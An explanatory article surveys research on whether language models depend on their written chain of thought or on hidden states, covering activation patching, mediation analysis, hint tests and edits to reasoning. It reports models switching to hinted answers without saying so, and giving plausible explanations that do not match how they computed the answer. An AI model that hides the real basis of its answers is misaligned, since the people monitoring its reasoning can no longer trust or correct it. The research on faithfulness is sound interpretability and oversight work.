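# Testing whether language models rely on internal state when they reason: text edits and activation patching

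## What internal state is and what it means to rely on it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. It tends to improve answers to problems with several steps. People can read it, so developers and safety researchers use it to find out how a model reached an answer, or to catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Both uses assume that the answer depends on the written words, but it may depend instead on numbers inside the model, called hidden states or activations, which do not appear in the transcript.

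Researchers test this in two main ways. One is to edit the model's input text, run the model again and check whether the answer changes. The other, called activation patching, is to keep the text the same and overwrite some of the hidden states. The results of the two methods do not always match because of how a model computes its hidden states from words.

### How a transformer produces text

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for inspecting models, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers.

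Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state.

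A layer has two parts. One is a small network, the multilayer perceptron, that works on each position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions. Write h(p) for the hidden state at position p as it enters a layer. An attention head, one of several that run side by side, multiplies h(p) by three learned matrices to get a query q(p), a key k(p) and a value v(p). Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of word order, the head then computes

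weight(p, j) = softmax over j ≤ p of [ q(p) · k(j) / √d ]

output(p) = sum over j ≤ p of weight(p, j) × v(j)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The better the query at position p matches the key at position j, the more of j's value flows to p. After one more matrix multiplication the output joins the residual stream at p.

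The condition j ≤ p means that a position has access only to itself and earlier positions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which treats language models as causal graphs, states that an activation at a later position never causes an activation at an earlier one.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, but only the prediction at the last position is used to extend the text. The software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again. Lincroft and colleagues stress that each run can use only the trained weights and the text so far.

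### The tokens fix the hidden states

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as a formula:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(0) is the user's input, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the new token. If the random seed counts as part of the call, M is a pure function, so the same tokens and seed always give the same result. Only the tokens need to be kept from one step to the next, which is why Levy and colleagues regard the reasoning tokens as carrying the computation's state.

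The tokens fully determine the contents of the KV cache, though it can look like a private memory that runs alongside the text. The cache stores the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer for later tokens to use. This avoids recomputing the hidden states at earlier positions, which never change because later tokens cannot affect them. The keys and values are a fixed function of the residual stream and the token's position, and the residual stream is a fixed function of the tokens.

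Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six open models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 with a full recomputation at every step, and the tokens were identical for all six models. They also ran a small model on two questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language of France. At a chosen layer, they replaced the whole residual stream of the France question with that of the Australia question, then let the model finish. At each of the 30 layers, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same output probabilities as in the Australia run, so no information about France remained outside the replaced vectors.

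The hidden states can also be used to recover the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They found no matching states in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from the states at all positions of one layer. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state.

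So text and state are not two independent stores, one of which an experimenter could empty while the other stayed full. A text edit changes both: with a new word in place, the model computes new hidden states at that position and at every later one. A patch changes the state alone. The word stays on the page while the vector above it comes from another run, a mismatch that no ordinary run produces. (The text that the model writes after the patch may of course change too.)

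Running a model with or without the cache is mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make the outputs differ. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two methods using three models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic. The outputs diverged every time, even under greedy decoding, because the methods add the same numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding. At 32 bits, the changed tokens disappeared. Qasim and colleagues report a perfect match, but their outputs were far shorter. That may explain the difference, since a rounding error changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. Outputs from commercial services can also vary, which an analysis quoted by Willison (2025) attributes to changing server load, because load alters how many requests the machine processes together. These differences don't give a model a hidden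 memory, but an experimenter should send the patched and unpatched runs through the same code at the same batch size, or some of the measured effects will be due to rounding.

The one real exception is models with latent chain of thought, whose intermediate steps are vectors that the model never converts into words. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an emerging design. Because these models have no written steps to edit, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies them by intervening on the vectors. The discussion below concerns ordinary transformers.

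### A two-step lookup and three questions

For example, suppose a prompt contains three facts with invented names: the keeper of Zorb is Mek, the rival of Mek is Tolu, and the rival of Sava is Brin. The question is "Who is the rival of the keeper of Zorb?" The model writes "Mek" as its intermediate step and then answers "Tolu".

The design follows *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), which used generated lookups of two to six steps. The names are invented so that the model can't recall the answer from training. The fact about Sava isn't needed for the original question, but it means that changing the step to "Sava" should change the answer to "Brin". The prompt and its variant, in which Sava is the keeper of Zorb, form a counterfactual pair. Almost any disturbance can make an answer wrong, so a change to "Brin" is much better evidence that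 the model used the content of the step than a change to just any other answer. The flip-to-target rate is the share of interventions that produce the predicted answer.

With this in hand, one can ask three different things about the step "Mek".

- Does the answer depend on the written word? To find out, replace "Mek" with "Sava" in the reasoning and let the model continue.
- Does it depend on the hidden states at that word? Here the text still reads "Mek", but the states at that position come from a run in which the model wrote "Sava".
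- Does it depend on hidden states that the word does not express?

A successful patch may not show that the model relies on an unexpressed state, because the hidden state at "Mek" also encodes the word "Mek" itself. Swapping in the state from "Sava" may do little more than swap the word, as happens in the lowest layers. Before the first layer, the hidden state is just the token's starting vector, so a patch there makes the model compute as though the text read "Sava". Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that their early-layer patches partly overlap with replacing the token, and *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) says the same about patches in another model, GPT-oss-20B.

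To isolate information in the hidden states that the written word doesn't express, we need two runs in which the model writes the same word. Suppose a second prompt says that Mek's rival is Brin instead of Tolu, and the model again writes "Mek". The facts come earlier in the text, so attention may already have carried the result of the second lookup to the position of "Mek", and the hidden states there can differ between the two prompts. We then replace those states in the first run with the ones from the second. If the answer changes from "Tolu" to "Brin", the states at "Mek" carried a result that a reader couldn't have got from the word. If the answer stays "Tolu", the model probably performed the second lookup later or at another position.

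If a model relies on a written word, it also relies on some hidden states, because words affect a transformer's output only through the states it computes from them. A patch at one layer and one position can easily miss those states.

### The causal graph and three kinds of effect

The example has four parts: the question with its facts (Q), the written reasoning (T), the hidden states at the reasoning tokens (H) and the answer (A). Q can influence A along three routes.

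| Route | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Q → T → H → A | The model writes "Mek", and the answer draws on the states that the word produces |
| Q → H → A | The states at "Mek" carry something from the prompt that the word does not express, such as "Tolu" |
| Q → A | The model gets "Tolu" directly from the states at the prompt's own tokens, and the step plays no part |

More arrows run within the reasoning, because the hidden states at each token help produce the next token. Every path from T to A passes through hidden states.

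Many papers use a coarser graph with only question, reasoning and answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) sorts models by which arrows are present, from a clean causal chain to "isolation", where the question alone determines the answer, and predicts that real behaviour will be a mixture. The coarse graph doesn't show the route from Q through H that bypasses the words, so anyone using it has to decide whether to count that route as part of the reasoning or as a shortcut. *CASE* (2026), a method for training models to answer from their reasoning, counts question information in the states at the reasoning tokens as mediated by the chain of thought, and uses separate changes to the visible text to check whether the words support the answer. That convention may be sensible for training, but it doesn't help much when someone monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because information on that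 route is as invisible to them as a direct shortcut.

To measure the routes, researchers borrow definitions from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let q be the original prompt and q′ the variant in which Sava is the keeper. Pick a mediator M, some quantity that lies between prompt and answer, and let M(q) be the value it takes under q. Let Y(q, m) be the probability of the answer "Brin" when the prompt is q and the mediator has the value m. Then:

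Total effect = Y(q′, M(q′)) − Y(q, M(q))

Direct effect = Y(q′, M(q)) − Y(q, M(q))

Mediated effect = Y(q, M(q′)) − Y(q, M(q))

The total effect compares two ordinary runs, one on each prompt. For the direct effect, the prompt changes while the mediator keeps its original value. For the mediated effect, the prompt stays the same while the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other prompt.

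Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, so that patients take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. To find the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. But one can observe that amount only by giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Language models avoid this problem because an experimenter can run the same weights on both prompts, save the mediator from one run and insert it into the other. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought this form of analysis to deep language models, and *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure as saving a component's output on the alternative input, then holding the component to that output during a run on the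 normal input.

On this view, a text edit and a patch both measure a mediated effect, but through different mediators. Pasting "Sava" into the reasoning under the original prompt tests the route through the words, because the model recomputes the hidden states at "Sava" with the original facts still in context. Patching in all the hidden states from the variant run tests the combined effect of that route and the one that bypasses the words. The difference between the two results would in principle show how much of the effect the words don't carry, but most patches cover only one layer and a few positions, so the comparison separates the routes less cleanly.

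In a linear system, the direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect, but transformers are not linear, so their effects need not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. He does not recover if he gets the treatment without aspirin or aspirin without the treatment, so the direct and mediated effects are both zero, yet the total effect is a full recovery. A model could behave like this patient if it answered "Brin" only when the prompt and the written step both pointed to Sava. Changing either one alone would leave the answer as "Tolu", and neither test would detect the dependence. An experimenter could detect it by measuring Pearl's controlled direct effect, which involves choosing the mediator's value. In this case, the experimenter would write "Sava" into the reasoning in both runs and change only the prompt.

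The meaning of "direct" also depends on the graph. In *The Hydra Effect*, it refers to the path from one component inside the network to the output that skips all later components, regardless of whether the model wrote any reasoning.

### Information that is present, and reasoning that sounds right

Reliance is causal dependence. An answer relies on something if changing that thing, with everything else held fixed, changes the answer. People often mistake two other findings for evidence of reliance.

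Researchers may be able to decode information from a hidden state even if the model doesn't rely on that state. Suppose a probe, a small trained classifier, reads "Tolu" off the state at "Mek". The state contains the information, but attention at the answer position may give it no weight and retrieve "Tolu" from the facts in the prompt. Pan and colleagues point out that correlational analysis in general establishes only that information is present. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, has the same limit. Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never show up as a top-ranked token.

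Finding information in a hidden state is weak evidence that the model uses it. If the last hidden state almost surely identifies the entire prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues report, then every detail of the prompt is in principle recoverable from it, including the spelling of names that have no bearing on the question. A probe is a stricter test because a simple classifier has to be able to pick out the information, but it still tests only whether the information is present. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* reports one for models that judge whether a solution is valid. Probes could decode the verdict from certain layers of GPT-oss-20B, and patching those same layers with activations from an invalid answer flipped the verdict reasonably often.

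The other finding is that the reasoning reads well. Levy and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which readers find convincing, from a faithful one, which reflects the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, an analysis of its internals found a mix of calculation and something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the result, the model generated an explanation based on the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that works out a number sequence but writes every term with ten added, then subtracts the ten before each new step. A reader would think the written terms were mistakes,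 although the program uses them to calculate the next ones.

If a model does better with written reasoning than without, that doesn't prove its answer depends on the reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) found that an intermediate structure can improve performance on a task without becoming the causal basis of the answer.

Researchers disagree about what a good explanation needs beyond reliance. Barez and colleagues require that the steps matter to the answer and that the answer depends on them, but they also require the reasoning to disclose all the critical causes and follow sound rules. By that standard, a chain of thought is unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Using mediation analysis, they found that reasoning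 that never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer. Their objection seems right about reliance, since omitting a hint is not evidence that the written steps had no effect on the answer. The objection is less helpful to a human monitor, who wants the reasoning to reveal the hint.

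## Editing the question and the written reasoning

### Hints in the question

The argument about omitted hints grew out of an experiment in which a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023, using cues such as an answer attributed to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their models followed the cues on hard reasoning tasks without mentioning them.

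In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

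Five of the six hints add text. In the Zorb example, with the candidate names listed as options, the added line might claim that a professor believes the answer is "Brin", that the model itself chose "Brin" in an earlier conversation, or that the automated grader expects "Brin". Another version puts the name in a metadata tag, and another presents it as stolen from the answer key. The sixth hint adds no words and only moves the wrong option to the top of the list. Young computes two rates:

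Influence rate = hinted runs whose answer moves to the hinted option ÷ all hinted runs

Acknowledgment rate = influenced runs whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ influenced runs

The influence rate is a flip-to-target rate, meaning it counts only switches to the hinted answer. Averaged over hints, it ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% across models. The acknowledgment rate, which Young calls faithfulness, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. It also varied a good deal with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of influenced runs, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

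These figures depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the influenced runs, while a keyword search backed by three other models found one in 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. Part of the gap arises because the keyword search counted any matching phrase, while Sonnet was asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

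The results also depend on which text one searches. Keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking passages but in only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also be brevity, because final answers are often short summaries that omit most of the thinking.

### Influence, route and mention

If the answer changes when a hint is added, the hint had an effect, but the change doesn't show how the hint affected the answer. Suppose the hint names "Brin" and the model answers "Brin". The model may have written that the keeper of Zorb is Sava and then followed that false step to its answer. Or it may have correctly written "Mek" at that step and answered "Brin" anyway, so that the hint's influence bypassed the written step. A hint test gives the same result in both cases.

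Zaman and Srivastava used Pearl's direct and mediated effects to measure how much a hint changes the probability of the hinted option directly and how much it does so through the written reasoning. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written without it. For the mediated effect, they left the hint out of the question and gave the model the reasoning that it had written with the hint.

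With the professor hint, the mediated effect (the hint's effect through the written reasoning) differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. A metadata tag that gave away the answer had a mostly direct effect, while black squares marking the correct options in the examples worked mostly through the reasoning. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, reasoning written under the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted option.

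When reasoning is pasted below a hinted question, the model recomputes the hidden states of the pasted words, as it does after any text edit. The hint can change these states without changing the words, so the "direct" effect includes any influence the hint has through the states at the reasoning tokens.

Whether the reasoning mentions a hint doesn't establish whether the answer depends on that reasoning. A chain can contain the false step that produces "Brin" without ever naming the professor, and a model that does name the professor may still reach its answer some other way. In the small models, at least 80% of the answers that changed to the hinted one came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain with three dots in those cases. The answer changed in more than 20% of them in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares.

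They also argue that many omissions result from compression, because sampling more chains turns up mentions of the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90%. This is weaker evidence, since more samples would raise the chance of a mention under almost any explanation. For the metadata tag and the black squares, however, sampling more chains barely raised this chance, so the models seem to omit those hints more systematically. The judge that detected mentions was poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall, but the results of the dots test held when they kept only chains containing no words from the hint.

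### Four edits to the reasoning

Editing the written reasoning tests more directly whether the model relies on the words. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four edits that later work has reused. Here they are for the Zorb question, where the original step is "The keeper of Zorb is Mek" and the answer is "Tolu".

| Edit | What replaces the step | If the answer is still "Tolu" | If the answer changes |
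|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Nothing; the model must answer at once | The model can do both lookups without the step | It needed the step, or the extra tokens to compute in |
| Inserted mistake | "The keeper of Zorb is Sava" | The step went unused, or the model repaired it | "Brin" points to use of the step; another name may be mere disturbance |
| Paraphrase | "It is Mek who keeps Zorb" | The exact wording didn't matter | Something in the wording mattered |
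| Filler | Dots of the same length | The model didn't need the name | It needed the name, or the dots broke the expected format |

Lanham and colleagues gave eight multiple-choice tests to an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. For truncation, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, asked for an answer and compared it with the answer after the full chain. If one plots the share of matching answers against the fraction of the chain that remains, the area above the curve measures how much the reasoning changes the answer. The area is zero if the answer never changes.

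The area varied widely across tests. It was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where the full chain of reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On easy school science questions, the area was 0.02. Researchers call reasoning post-hoc when the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, and nearly all the reasoning on the science questions fits that description.

Reliance on the written reasoning did not track how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the area was 0.26, the second highest of the eight. So written reasoning can change answers from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. *Breaking the Chain* found the reverse, with an intermediate structure that improved performance without becoming the basis of the answer.

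For the inserted mistake, another model wrote a false version of one sentence in the reasoning, and the assistant continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The altered step said 20% instead of 24%. The assistant calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The assistant had used the false number, but because 6% was not an option, a reader who saw only the final letters could not have told this case from a random error.

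On every test, adding mistakes to the reasoning changed the answer more often than truncating it did, though the ranking of the tests stayed nearly the same. Resampling may account for some of the difference. The assistant sampled a new continuation after each mistake, and a new sample sometimes ends in a different answer even if the text is unedited.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often the answer with reasoning differed from the answer without it. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less as models grew and as the sums got easier. They describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning. A plainer description is that a model relies less on written reasoning for sums it can already do without it. They acknowledge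 that they couldn't independently observe the model's internal process, so each test can rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful but can't establish that it is faithful.

### Filler and paraphrase in later models

The other two edits gave null results in 2023, though later work has complicated both findings. Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, which suggested that reasoning helped through its content and not through the extra computation that more tokens allow. When a model that had not seen the question reworded the start of the chain, accuracy barely changed, which was evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

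Filler tokens such as dots carry no information, but each one adds a position where the model can compute and attend to the question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, although Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from it on common benchmarks. Learning to use filler was hard. When training mixed filler with reasoning that adapted to each problem, performance with filler stayed at baseline on the longer problems.

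More recent models gain from filler tokens without special training. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that placing counting text before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it answered without written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains in open models. On a task that asks for the sum of two recalled facts, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's score from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%.

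In *Reading Between the Dots*, filler helped only when it was placed between the question and the answer, and had no effect before the question. We would expect this if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because positions before the question have no access to it. The result also makes it less likely that the gain came merely from changing the prompt, which models are sensitive to.

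So if the model still answers "Tolu" after a row of dots in a filler test, it may have found Tolu directly from the prompt, or it may have done the intermediate lookup at the dots. Either way, it didn't need the written name. The reported gains from filler are only three to nine points, too small to explain a benefit as large as the fifteen points that reasoning added on AQuA.

The main new evidence on paraphrase comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve, and on smaller sets in science and logic. They cut each model's own chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits and sampled eight continuations. Two edits, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase, were meant to be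 harmless. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic.

The models usually recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations ended in the right answer. Paraphrasing, though supposedly harmless, lowered accuracy most consistently. It also shortened the remaining reasoning in seven of the nine models, by about 60% in three of them, but more than tripled its length in the other two.

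von Recum and colleagues trace the drop to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". These appear in about 15% of sentences in untouched chains, but in only 7% of the paraphrased text and 8% of what the models wrote after it. The paraphrasing model had removed the hesitation, and the reasoning models carried on in the same assured style. So wording can matter without hiding any information about the answer. The comparison is uneven, though, because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut while the other edits touched only the last step. The chains that Lanham and colleagues paraphrased were a few sentences long and probably contained little self-checking to lose, which would explain why they saw no effect.

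### Changing one step and making the model continue

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) expand the inserted-mistake test into a larger experiment. They take a chain of reasoning that led to a correct answer, change one step, delete everything after it and have the model continue from the changed step. The model continues in the same turn because asking for the answer in a new turn can prompt it to solve the question from scratch.

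One of their examples is a problem in which someone has five apples and buys three more. The altered step says that she buys seven, for a total of 12. The continuation can then go three ways:

- Silent bypass: the model writes that she has eight apples and never mentions the seven.
- Self-correction: it writes that the problem says three, not seven, and then gets eight.
- Error propagation: it continues with 12 and answers wrongly.

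In the Zorb example, the altered step is "The keeper of Zorb is Sava". If the model then answers "Tolu" without correcting the step, it has bypassed it. If it first writes that the keeper is Mek, it has corrected the step. If it uses Sava's rival and answers "Brin", it has propagated the error.

The main results cover 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on three test sets. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) contains difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy is the model's score on the unedited questions.

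| Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |

The altered step led to a wrong answer more often on test sets that were harder for the model. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer starts to depend on its written reasoning as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' results on model size and on addition.

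However, the edits differed across the three test sets. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator, while on the other two they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To separate the effect of the kind of edit from that of task difficulty, Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations of edit and task. They used multistep arithmetic, from BBH, as their hard mathematics task. The figures are rates of error propagation.

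| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raises the rate in both rows. But on the hard task the kind of edit makes a difference of 46 points, which is hard to reconcile with Jia and Mu's headline figure that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation explained by a regression and the kind of edit for 0.8%. In that regression, multistep arithmetic forms the top level of difficulty and contains only numerical edits, so the two influences can't be separated there. Jia and Mu note this imbalance, and when they merged that level with the rest of BBH, difficulty still accounted for 97.1%. On BBH's logic and counting tasks, numerical edits did slightly less damage than false statements, probably because a changed number is irrelevant in a problem that isn't arithmetic.

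Jia and Mu's best evidence is the variation between MMLU subjects, where the format and the kinds of edit stay the same. Error propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model scored 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it scored 36%. The pattern recurred in Llama-3.1-8B, with rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% on the three test sets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had much lower rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. They attribute this to training that encourages self-checking. However, they edited only the steps after this model's long thinking passage, so it may still have had the correct working to draw on.

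### How far the labels can be trusted

Whether a continuation counts as bypass or self-correction depends on the instructions given to the judge, which is another language model. When Jia and Mu used four versions of the prompt to re-judge the continuations with correct answers, the share labelled bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In one hard case, the edit inserts the claim that "not(True)" evaluates to True, and the model then computes with the right value without commenting on the claim. Under the prompt used for the main results, the judge labels this a correction made through calculation. Two human annotators who labelled 500 continuations counted such cases as bypass, so the published figures overstate self-correction. The annotators agreed with the published three-way labels only 76% of the time.

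Error propagation is a firmer category because it requires a wrong final answer. Jia and Mu re-judged only the other continuations, so its identical rate under all four prompts is not evidence of robustness. Human annotators agreed with the published labels on error propagation in 96% of cases overall, but in a subsample of BBH continuations that the automatic rule had marked wrong, they judged 40% of the answers to be correct. In a random sample of 60 continuations, they found error propagation rates of 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH. The datasets rank in the same order as in the main table, but the gap between MMLU and BBH may be much smaller than the one reported there.

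A wrong answer may also differ from the one that the edit predicts, especially on a problem that the model can barely solve. Jia and Mu checked whether words found only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. They did so more often after error propagation than after bypass, but the differences were small (3.8% against 1.9% on MMLU, and 1.7% against 0.8% on BBH). Varying the size of the numerical errors had almost no effect on the rates. Neither check measures a flip-to-target rate, so the experiment is better evidence that hard problems are easy to derail than of how often the model used the content of the false step.

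### Reading the outcome from hidden states, and trying to change it

Jia and Mu then tested whether the hidden states around the altered step could be used to predict which of the three outcomes would follow. A probe predicted the outcome correctly 75.3% of the time, eight percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. An earlier version had scored 99.9% because its labels were based on keywords, which matched the kind of edit so closely that the probe could succeed by recognising the edit.

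They next tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states as the model writes. They took the direction that best separated error propagation from the other outcomes and added it at layer 21 of 42, at strengths from −10 to +10. None of the 726 bypass runs became wrong. Of the 726 error-propagation runs, 682 stayed wrong, and random directions had about the same effect as the chosen one. When they used eight directions at once at the strongest setting, 14 of 57 error-propagation examples changed.

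The states carry some information about what the model will do, but steering them along the probe's direction barely changes what it does. A probe can detect a by-product of the process that decides the outcome, and changing the by-product doesn't affect that process. Hidden states must matter in a transformer, so the failure shows only that this form of steering, at the layers and strengths tested, is a poor way to manipulate them.

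### When the answer stays the same

If the model still answers "Tolu" after reading the edited step "The keeper of Zorb is Sava", it may not have used the step, or it may have compared the step with the prompt and corrected it. The final answer doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

When von Recum and colleagues inserted an invented fact about multiples of nine into a model's reasoning, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after most edits and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Expressing doubt seems to help the model recover. When the experimenters added "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start of a logic chain, the recovery rate rose by 20.5 points on average. After most other edits, adding it raised the rate by three points or less.

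Repair also lengthens the reasoning. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, the models wrote between 53% and 665% more reasoning than in the original chain. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would see almost no effect, even though the edit had changed most of the text that followed, so the length and content of the continuation belong in the results alongside the answer. Silent repair remains a problem, as the judges' disagreement over "not(True)" shows, because a model may use the false claim as a signal to recheck without showing this in the text.

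Even a true bypass is evidence about only one step of the chain. Jia and Mu write that if the model recovers the correct answer, the written reasoning did not determine the output. But their model keeps writing after the edit. It could ignore the false step, write "Mek" again in the next sentence and then rely entirely on that new word. Their 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on reasoning written after the edit. Truncating the reasoning and requiring an immediate answer rules this out, but it also removes the model's room to compute.

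### When the answer changes

A changed answer is also ambiguous. After the edit, the keeper of Zorb is Mek in the prompt but Sava in the reasoning. The model would rarely face such a contradiction in an ordinary run, so its answer may reflect how it resolves conflicts between sources, not how it normally gets from a step to an answer. It could reread the whole text, let the latest statement override the prompt, and answer "Brin", even though it had taken "Tolu" straight from the facts in the original run.

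In an extreme example, 97.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's continuations were empty after Jia and Mu inserted a firm assertion of a wrong number into its GSM8K reasoning. The model had treated the assertion as the final answer and stopped. This counts as error propagation under their rules, but they describe it as deference and leave it out of their headline results. A model may also recognise an edit as foreign and behave differently for that reason. Resampling a step from the model itself produces less artificial text.

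An edit can also change the answer by breaking the format the model expects. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. At moments when the assistant should have stayed silent, the model chose to speak 98.9% of the time with reasoning switched off, compared with 23.2% with reasoning on. Anything that disrupts the reasoning might therefore push the model towards speaking, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

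Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, nearly all of them towards speaking. They use the 12.6-point difference to estimate how much the content of the first half contributes, since fewer decisions change when that half is kept. They call the effect modest but reliable, and conclude that truncation alone overstates reliance on content.

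The control is not perfect. Filler removes the content as well as disturbing the format, so the 40.3% can't all be due to format. A shortened chain and a full-length run of filler may also disturb the format to different degrees. Still, the comparison shows that a raw count of changed answers can't measure how much a model relies on what the text says.

Mendi and Bent trained the model with a reward for correct decisions and a bonus when cutting its reasoning short would have changed the decision. The difference between truncation and filler was 12.6 points before training and did not increase in any of three training runs, where it was 6.3 to 11.0 points. A model can earn this bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, without depending more on its content.

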